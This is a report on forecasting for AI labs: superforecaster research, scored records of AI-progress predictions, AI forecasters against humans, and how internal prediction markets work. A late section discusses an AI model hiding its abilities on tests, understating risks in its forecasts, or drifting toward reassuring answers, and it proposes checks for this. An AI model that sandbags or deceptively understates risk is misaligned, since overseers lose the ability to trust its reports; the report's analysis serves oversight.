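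About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, so a lab should expect someone who scores two standard deviations better than average this year to score about 1.3 standard deviations better than average next year.

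The project's interventions also made a difference. This table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on questions open for at least a month. The project used a scale from 0 to 2, so these scores are double what they would be on the scale used above.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
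| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training covered skills such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years. It took less than an hour, so any lab could try it.

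The project's best method for combining forecasts weighted people differently, discounted old forecasts and pushed the result away from 50%. AI Impacts reports that people with better records and those who updated more often got more weight. It also reports that the project's official forecasts beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%, but that figure combines the effects of weighting, training, teams and elite selection, so it doesn't show how much weighting contributed. Some individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined forecast, which suggests that much of the gain came from finding them. An expert told AI Impacts that pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% may have worked only by luck.

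### Criticism of the results

Aldous questioned whether one year's top scores were strong enough evidence of ability to justify picking elite teams. The superforecasters' continued success is a partial answer. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, for two years in a row, they defied expectations that they would fall back towards the average. But by then they were also working with other excellent forecasters, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. We therefore can't tell how much of their continued success came from the ability they started with and how much came from later help and effort.

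The scoring also let people improve their scores by waiting until the answer was clearer, because it averaged each person's errors only from the day of their first forecast. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed four years of the project's data, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, with scores that took timing into account as well as accuracy. Elite teams still had an advantage on these scores, but training and ordinary teamwork no longer had a detectable effect.

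This weakens the case for training but doesn't settle whether it works. Schuler and colleagues were testing many variables at once, so they used very wide 99.92% confidence intervals and could have missed a modest effect. Mellers and colleagues had also found that training and teams still helped after they adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated.

Schuler and colleagues recommend a time-weighted score that counts errors more heavily as the question nears its end, because forecasting should be easier by then. A lab may want the opposite, because a warning three months before a model reaches a capability threshold is more useful than one the day before. The simplest solution is to set common deadlines, such as three months, one month and one week before the answer is due, and keep a separate score for each.

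### Building records faster at a lab

A lab can ask its forecasters many smaller questions, since it can't make more capability calls just to test them. Before each new model is ready, staff could forecast its benchmark scores, how many of an outside tester's challenges it will solve, and whether testers will get past its safeguards within two weeks. They could also forecast the number of security incidents next month. Everyone in the programme should answer a shared set of questions, and specialists should answer extra ones.

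At 20 questions a month, staff would answer 475 in about two years. But results on the same model tend to rise and fall together. If the score gaps on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions give only as much information as about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above ten. The lab should therefore spread its questions across different models, subjects and months. It should also favour questions on which staff disagree, because doubling the gap between two forecasts cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter.

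Ability tests could give some information sooner. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, note that short cognitive tests help predict forecasting performance. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The test might work less well at an AI lab, where most people would presumably score high on reasoning tests. It also can't show whether someone will report an unwelcome probability to their boss.

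Staff can game small questions in ways that volunteers forecasting elections can't. An engineer who has forecast a low benchmark score could put less effort into the test setup, and a manager who has forecast few incidents could classify a borderline case as something else. The lab should exclude a forecast from a person's record when that person can influence the result.

Someone can also build a good record by copying. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York in which the runner-up took his probabilities from bookmakers' odds. He finished only 0.002 points behind the winner, who wrote the article and thinks his own win was probably luck. A lab that shows everyone the current average will produce many such records, so it should hide forecasts until the deadline and check whether adding a person's forecasts makes the group's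 average more accurate.

Staff turnover makes forecasting records less useful when questions take a long time to resolve. If 15% of staff leave each year, the chance that two forecasters will both still be there after two years is only about 50%. Questions that resolve within weeks help, and the lab can keep scoring the open forecasts of people who leave. Deleting their records may make the remaining staff look better or worse than they are. New employees' forecasts should start with the same weight as an average forecaster's, and the lab should adjust that weight gradually as their questions resolve.

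### Does skill on small questions carry over to catastrophes?

A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is some evidence of good judgement about how fast models improve. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe also requires knowledge of attackers, safeguards and how institutions respond, which benchmark questions hardly test. Someone whose 30% and 70% forecasts are well calibrated may still give a probability of 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. The lab would need nearly 2,000 questions about such rare events to detect the error.

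The Good Judgment Project's questions were about politics and economics and usually closed within months. AI Impacts warns that the results may not generalise to technology or to more distant events, and notes that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looked at the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought the various catastrophes were by 2100.

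In this tournament, accurate short-term forecasters were about as likely to be worried about catastrophic risk as inaccurate ones, and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. A lab therefore couldn't settle a dispute about that risk by siding with whoever had the better short-term record. This doesn't show that skill fails to transfer to long-term forecasts, because nobody knows yet whose long-term forecasts are right.

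Choosing small questions that bear directly on the large one should help. Tetlock has proposed replacing a vague long-term question with several precise ones whose answers would change a reasonable person's mind about it. For a question about a cyberattack, the precise ones might include whether a model will find a working attack on a named system, whether outsiders will get past the model's safeguards, and how long defenders will take to fix the flaw.

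In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, a former member of the Good Judgment Project argues that tournaments reveal more about the forecasters than about the world. A good tournament question is whether North Korea will launch a certain missile by a certain date, but a government wants to know how worried to be about North Korea. The article recommends tournaments mainly for finding people worth consulting.

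That seems the right use for a lab's small questions too. If a forecaster does badly on them for two years, the lab has reason to doubt her estimates of larger risks. If she does well, the lab should listen to her about those risks but still examine her argument.

### The harm of judging people on one outcome

Even a lab that keeps careful records will be tempted to ignore them after a disaster. Suppose it reprimands analysts whenever an event they gave a 10% chance happens. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes ten such forecasts about unrelated events has a 65% chance of being reprimanded at least once. She will soon learn to make vague statements like "we can't rule it out" instead of giving probabilities.

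In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often this had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed quietly. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who judged the project by this question alone would have concluded that training and teamwork made forecasts worse.

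Mellers and Horowitz, in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, compare blaming analysts for their latest mistake to a game of ping-pong. When critics blame intelligence analysts for missing an attack, as they did after September 11, the analysts become more willing to raise the alarm. When critics then blame them for seeing a threat that wasn't there, as with Iraq's weapons, they become more willing to dismiss the evidence. A lab could do the same to its staff by blaming them for failing to predict an incident one year and for needlessly delaying a launch the next. Staff would then shift their forecasts in response to the latest reprimand, and the lab could no longer use their track records to tell who forecasts well.

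## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

A lab deciding whose forecasts to trust can start with outsiders' forecasts about AI, many of which have now resolved. They give a fair picture of how well outside experts and superforecasters perform, and increasingly of how well AI systems do. Much less is known about lab staff, because labs don't publish scored forecasts by their employees. The evidence on insiders comes from lab leaders' public remarks and a few estimates in official documents.

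### Forecasts that labs commissioned

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict whether the launch would push other labs to race. It asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect signs of racing. According to the GPT-4 system card, the forecasters expected less racing if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3.

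OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, so nobody can check what a delay would have done. It could still have scored the forecasts for the launch it chose, but outsiders can't, because the system card gives no probabilities and doesn't list the signs of racing. Labs did race afterwards, as the forecasters feared, though they might have done so even if OpenAI had waited.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, reasoning about themselves, and self-proliferation, which included tasks such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a language model on a new server. They found no strong dangerous capabilities. Professional forecasters predicted when models would do well on the tests, so their forecasts can be checked against later results. Their median dates ranged from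 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

The cyberattack tests were mostly exercises like those in hacking competitions. Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system in August 2026 were much harder, so models have almost certainly reached the cyberattack milestone, and fairly early in the forecasters' range. The other three milestones are harder to grade from the news. They depend on scores on specific tests, so someone would have to run current models on the 2024 versions of those tests.

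### Benchmarks that fell early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament how AI would score on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

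| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But general progress in AI would raise all four scores, so this was closer to one big surprise than to four. The difference between the groups would still have mattered to a lab that prepares for anything with at least a 20% chance. It would have prepared for three of these results using the experts' forecasts, and for one using the superforecasters'.

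The experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI because they were more inclined to expect progress in general. In the same tournament, they were less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

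Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

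A later group did better on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group graded 421 people who had answered a survey run by the website AI Digest:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
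| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, yet even they predicted only about half the actual revenue. They also expected three times as much public concern as there was. On Cybench, many misjudged the labs' incentives as well as the models, because they thought labs would avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny.

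Three of the survey's questions concerned OpenAI's own capability ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium during 2025, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill with much confidence, but OpenAI could easily have asked its staff the same questions.

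### Biological risk and errors in both directions

Many forecasters had underestimated the chance of a higher rating for biological weapons because they doubted that a model could do much for a beginner. The Forecasting Research Institute found similar doubts in a 2025 study of 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought this would take until at least 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

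Epoch AI cites this kind of result as evidence that forecasters drastically underestimated uplift, the extra ability people get from using a model. But a model can do well on a written test without helping a beginner do the work by hand. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested uplift more directly in a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models available in mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

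Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the predictions of 77 forecasters. This table gives the share of novices each group expected to complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

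The actual percentages represent five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, which still excludes the superforecasters' prediction of 16%. The virologists knew the most about the work but forecast least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

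Forecasters therefore expected the test result and OpenAI's higher rating to come later than they did, and overestimated the practical benefit of the models of mid-2025. These errors are compatible, because a lab may raise a rating as a precaution. Epoch AI also thought that GPT-5.2, which is newer than the models in the trial, met the standard for the high rating. But if a lab scored its staff only on how well they predicted its ratings, it could end up rewarding people more for knowing how cautious the company is than for knowing biology.

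The two studies also suggest that people are poor at forecasting their own reactions. Experts in the first study said that a model matching the virologists would raise the yearly risk fivefold. A model had done this by the time of the second study, yet the median forecaster still gave only a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The studies used different people and wording, so their results aren't directly comparable. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

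### Two Millennium Prize problems in one autumn

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of experts (AI scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025 it asked them whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems. People had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. The experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

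About a year later, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

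Events with a 10% chance do happen, so one of them doesn't show that the panel forecast badly. But forecasts made much closer to the event were no better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Just before the Riemann announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many users hadn't updated their forecasts, so the crowd probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

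Traders may then have overreacted. On Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, the price of a contract on someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but the jump was too large.

The wording of these questions can make a forecast look better or worse than the thinking behind it. Some panel members gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so they were partly forecasting when the committee would award the prize. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof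 doesn't meet that standard, because Alpöge guided the work. A forecaster could therefore be right about that question despite badly misjudging how soon AI would help solve these problems.

The panel also had trouble with a forecast only eight months ahead. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

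In the same survey, the median expert date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, but the question asked when most panel members would agree that it existed, assuming they did so before 2100. Someone who expects the technology in 2035 but thinks the panel will be slow to agree should give a later date. After critics objected to a similar question earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had described the answers in *Introducing LEAP*.

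### Who saw the research speed-up coming

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the same institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple its pace. They gave probabilities that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%.

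The question measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. Doubling both computing power and the efficiency of the methods increases effective compute fourfold. METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Their medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so agreeing on that milestone would remove most of their disagreement about a tripling.

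The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences of AI progress than about its speed. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. Assuming a threefold acceleration didn't close the gap. A lab that asked its advisers only how fast AI would improve might think they agreed, then get opposite advice from them about what to do.

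The 8% forecast now looks low, although METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled doesn't resolve the pilot's question. The estimate covers one company, uses a benchmark index instead of effective compute, and starts from a more recent baseline. The answer would be yes only if progress averaged the threefold pace over two full years, starting by January 2027.

Other well-informed outsiders expected less than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's staff came closer. They privately estimated just below two times in August, and they gave a figure of 1.5 or more in a September system card. But they were using data that outsiders couldn't see to estimate a speed-up already under way, which is easier than forecasting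 one a year ahead. METR's range of plausible values also goes down to 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

### Dated predictions by people at the labs

Public predictions by lab leaders are a poor substitute for their internal forecasts, because in public the leaders are also addressing investors, recruits and governments. Leaders seldom give a probability and often don't specify what would make a prediction correct.

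| Prediction | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | Wrong. At the end of 2025 the best model still failed about 27% of OSWorld's simple computer tasks |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025: his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half | Nearly right on the date, wrong on the company. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution about 20 months later |
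| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Impossible to grade fairly, because he didn't say whose code |
| Anthropic, March 2025: systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open. The Riemann proof makes it look plausible in mathematics, but not yet in most fields |

Hassabis's prediction was more accurate than a prominent sceptic's. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI's solution came 15 months later. Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones tended to ignore or dismiss what companies said. Discounting a company's claims about its own products made forecasts less accurate in this case, though it is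 usually sensible.

Former employees have made more detailed predictions. In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that models would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A scorecard two years later left that prediction open and found that AI revenue was well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year. AI Digest's forecasters, by contrast, had underestimated AI revenue in 2025.

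### Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions

Daniel Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired him a year later. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the 2021 post for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Not every date in it was close. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a high level in 2022.

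People remember the post because it turned out well, which makes it weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If 200 people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of looking prescient by luck, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. Nobody knows how many comparable scenarios readers have forgotten. A post full of specific claims is much harder to get right by luck than a single number, but readers can overlook the claims that failed.

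AI 2027 is a fairer test, because many people were following it before its accuracy was known. Kokotajlo, the superforecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues published it in April 2025. It describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

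The grade depends on how one counts. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, or a median of 84%, though the AI Futures Project considers this a worse measure. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count from April 2026, classed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. That is 51% of all the predictions, 61% if one excludes the nine that nobody could test yet, and 87% if one also excludes the 13 labeled "emerging".

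By November, Mowshowitz thought the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Both grades could be right, because one covers benchmarks in 2025 and the other covers the speed of research in 2026. The scenario's authors also moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had thought the original dates too early. Supporters can now quote the original forecast and critics the later one. A track record avoids this by scoring every forecast for as long as it stood.

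Lists of failed forecasts have a similar problem. Alexander points to a long list of cases in which forecasters underestimated AI, but such a list leaves out Musk's prediction, the wet-lab trial and the slower parts of AI 2027. On the questions covered here, forecasters most often underestimated benchmark scores, progress in mathematics and revenue. They tended to overestimate how quickly these gains would affect the public or help people doing laboratory work.

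### AI forecasters against superforecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions about world events. Most of the leading systems pair a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with software that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines several forecasts.

The best current evidence comes from tournaments in which Metaculus compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on live questions. The gap between the two teams is the difference in their logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind, which on a yes-or-no question is like giving 57% to the right answer when the professionals give 70%. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, according to Metaculus. On December 1, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported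 a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is like 69.8% against 70% and far too small to distinguish from luck.

The best individual human forecasters are still slightly better than the best AI systems. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of the ten best AI systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

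Extrapolating the trend again worked well on ForecastBench, a standing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, the institute extended the trend and projected that AI would reach parity with superforecasters in late 2026 (*How well can large language models predict the future*). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*).

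In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the institute's comparison. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better when they work in teams and update their predictions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem, because the professionals and the machines answer the same new questions.

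A more important objection for a lab is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the prices they were given. Those forecasters included the superforecasters, so the weakness isn't limited to machines. But a question about an unreleased model has no market price to copy, so a system that does well by following markets may do much worse on it.

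People on both sides of the debate over whether AI can match the best human forecasters have commercial interests in the answer. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), but by then he was working with an AI forecasting company. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warned that claims of parity hadn't ruled out luck or leakage, in which a system tested on past events finds information from after the forecast date. Metaculus's live questions rule out most leakage, but luck remains a problem when a season has only about 100 shared questions.

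### What AI forecasters could add in a lab

The main advantage of AI forecasters is cost. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch colds half as often by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. At $8 per question, a lab could ask 100 questions a week for about $42,000 a year and see how each forecast changed as new test results arrived. It could also score the system on those questions and learn within months whether its forecasts were accurate.

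A lab would mostly ask about AI progress, though, and AI forecasters seem to share human forecasters' weakness on that subject. Around the time of the Riemann proof, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later acknowledged that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that something had happened.

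AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a serious cyberattack is if the lab releases a model now and how likely it is if the lab waits three months. Release decisions depend on these comparisons. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found this weakness about a year ago and is working on a new test.

Managers may also ignore AI forecasts that contradict their own views. Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which his own movement is spending heavily to promote. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the systems weren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his worldview. He may be right about the treaty, but an executive with a launch date could use the same excuse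 to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

A lab will want to use its own model, because questions about unreleased models involve secrets that it can't send to another company. This creates a conflict of interest, because the lab trains the model and may unintentionally teach it to give reassuring answers, for example by rewarding answers that staff like. Employees also choose the prompt and how many times to run it. Suppose the answers vary randomly around 20%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Someone who runs the model ten times and reports only the lowest answer will report about 12% on average. The lab can prevent this by fixing the prompt and the number of runs beforehand and recording the average.

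A model with aims of its own is harder to deal with. A model that can hide its abilities on a test, as Astra could when researchers pushed it to, could also understate a risk in a forecast. A model's forecast of whether the lab can trust it is very weak evidence, because a trustworthy model and a deceptive one could both forecast a low risk. Good scores on elections and interest rates wouldn't help, since a deceptive model would have no reason to get those wrong.

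The lab could run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers without sending secrets to a competitor. That model would have less connection to the decision than the lab's best model, but it would probably be weaker and might have learned similar habits from similar data. The lab could also give both models the same evidence twice, once with its own name on it and once with a competitor's. If its own model estimates the risk at 5% under the lab's name and 15% under the competitor's, the lab has found a bias that it would struggle to measure in its staff.

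## How internal prediction markets work and how accurate they are

An AI forecaster can use only the evidence someone gives it, and much of what a lab knows about an unreleased model is in its employees' heads. An internal prediction market gives employees a reason to act on what they know. They trade contracts, usually for play money, and the company uses the price as a forecast.

### What the price of a contract means

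Suppose a lab opens a market on whether outside testers will get past a new model's safeguards within two weeks. Each contract pays 1 token if they succeed and nothing if they fail. An employee who thinks the testers have a 70% chance expects a contract to pay 0.70 tokens on average. If the price is 0.50, she expects to gain 0.20 tokens per contract, and her buying pushes the price up. Colleagues who think the price is too high sell, which pushes it down. Trading stops when nobody with tokens left thinks the price is far enough off to trade on, so a final price of 0.60 is roughly the traders' joint estimate of a 60% chance.

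The market price only roughly matches traders' average belief, because it also depends on how much they can stake. Suppose 30 traders think an event has a 40% chance, 70 think it has a 5% chance, and each has one token to spend. At a price of 0.30, the first group can together buy 100 "yes" contracts, and the second can buy 100 "no" contracts at 0.70 each. The market therefore settles at 30%, although the average belief is 15.5% and the median is 5%. The economist Charles Manski described this effect in 2006. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, cite later work showing that the error can go in either direction, depending on traders' information and attitudes to risk.

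### Hanson's automated market maker

In an ordinary market, every buyer needs a seller. If only six people at a lab know anything about a question, one of them may want to trade and find nobody to trade with. Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts any trade.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built the program from the logarithmic score. The market opens with a forecast, and anyone may replace the current forecast with her own. When the question resolves, she receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the company pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade.

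Traders see only contracts and prices. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts the program has sold, and let *b* be the liquidity parameter, a number the company chooses. The program keeps track of a cost function:

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trade costs however much it raises *C*, and the current price of a "yes" contract is

price = e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

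Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 50% and *C* is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who believes the chance is 70% should keep buying until the price reaches 70%, because up to that point every contract costs less than she thinks it is worth. This takes 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 84.7 contracts. *C* rises to 120.4, so she pays 51.1 tokens. If the event happens she collects 84.7 and makes a profit of 33.6, and if it doesn't she loses the 51.1. By her own estimate, she expects to gain

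0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1 = 8.2 tokens

Now suppose a colleague thinks the chance is 60%. He sells 44.2 contracts for 28.8 tokens, and the price falls to 60%. If the event happens, he loses 15.4 tokens, and the two traders together make 18.2. The company would have paid the same amount to one person who moved the price straight from 50% to 60%.

The company can lose at most 69.3 tokens in this market, which happens if traders become certain of the answer and are right. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the general limit as *b* times the logarithm of the number of possible answers, provided all the answers start at the same price. For other starting prices, *LOPMM* (2026) shows that the loss is *b* × ln(closing price ÷ opening price), using the prices of the correct answer. The company can therefore lose 460.5 tokens in a market that opens at 1%.

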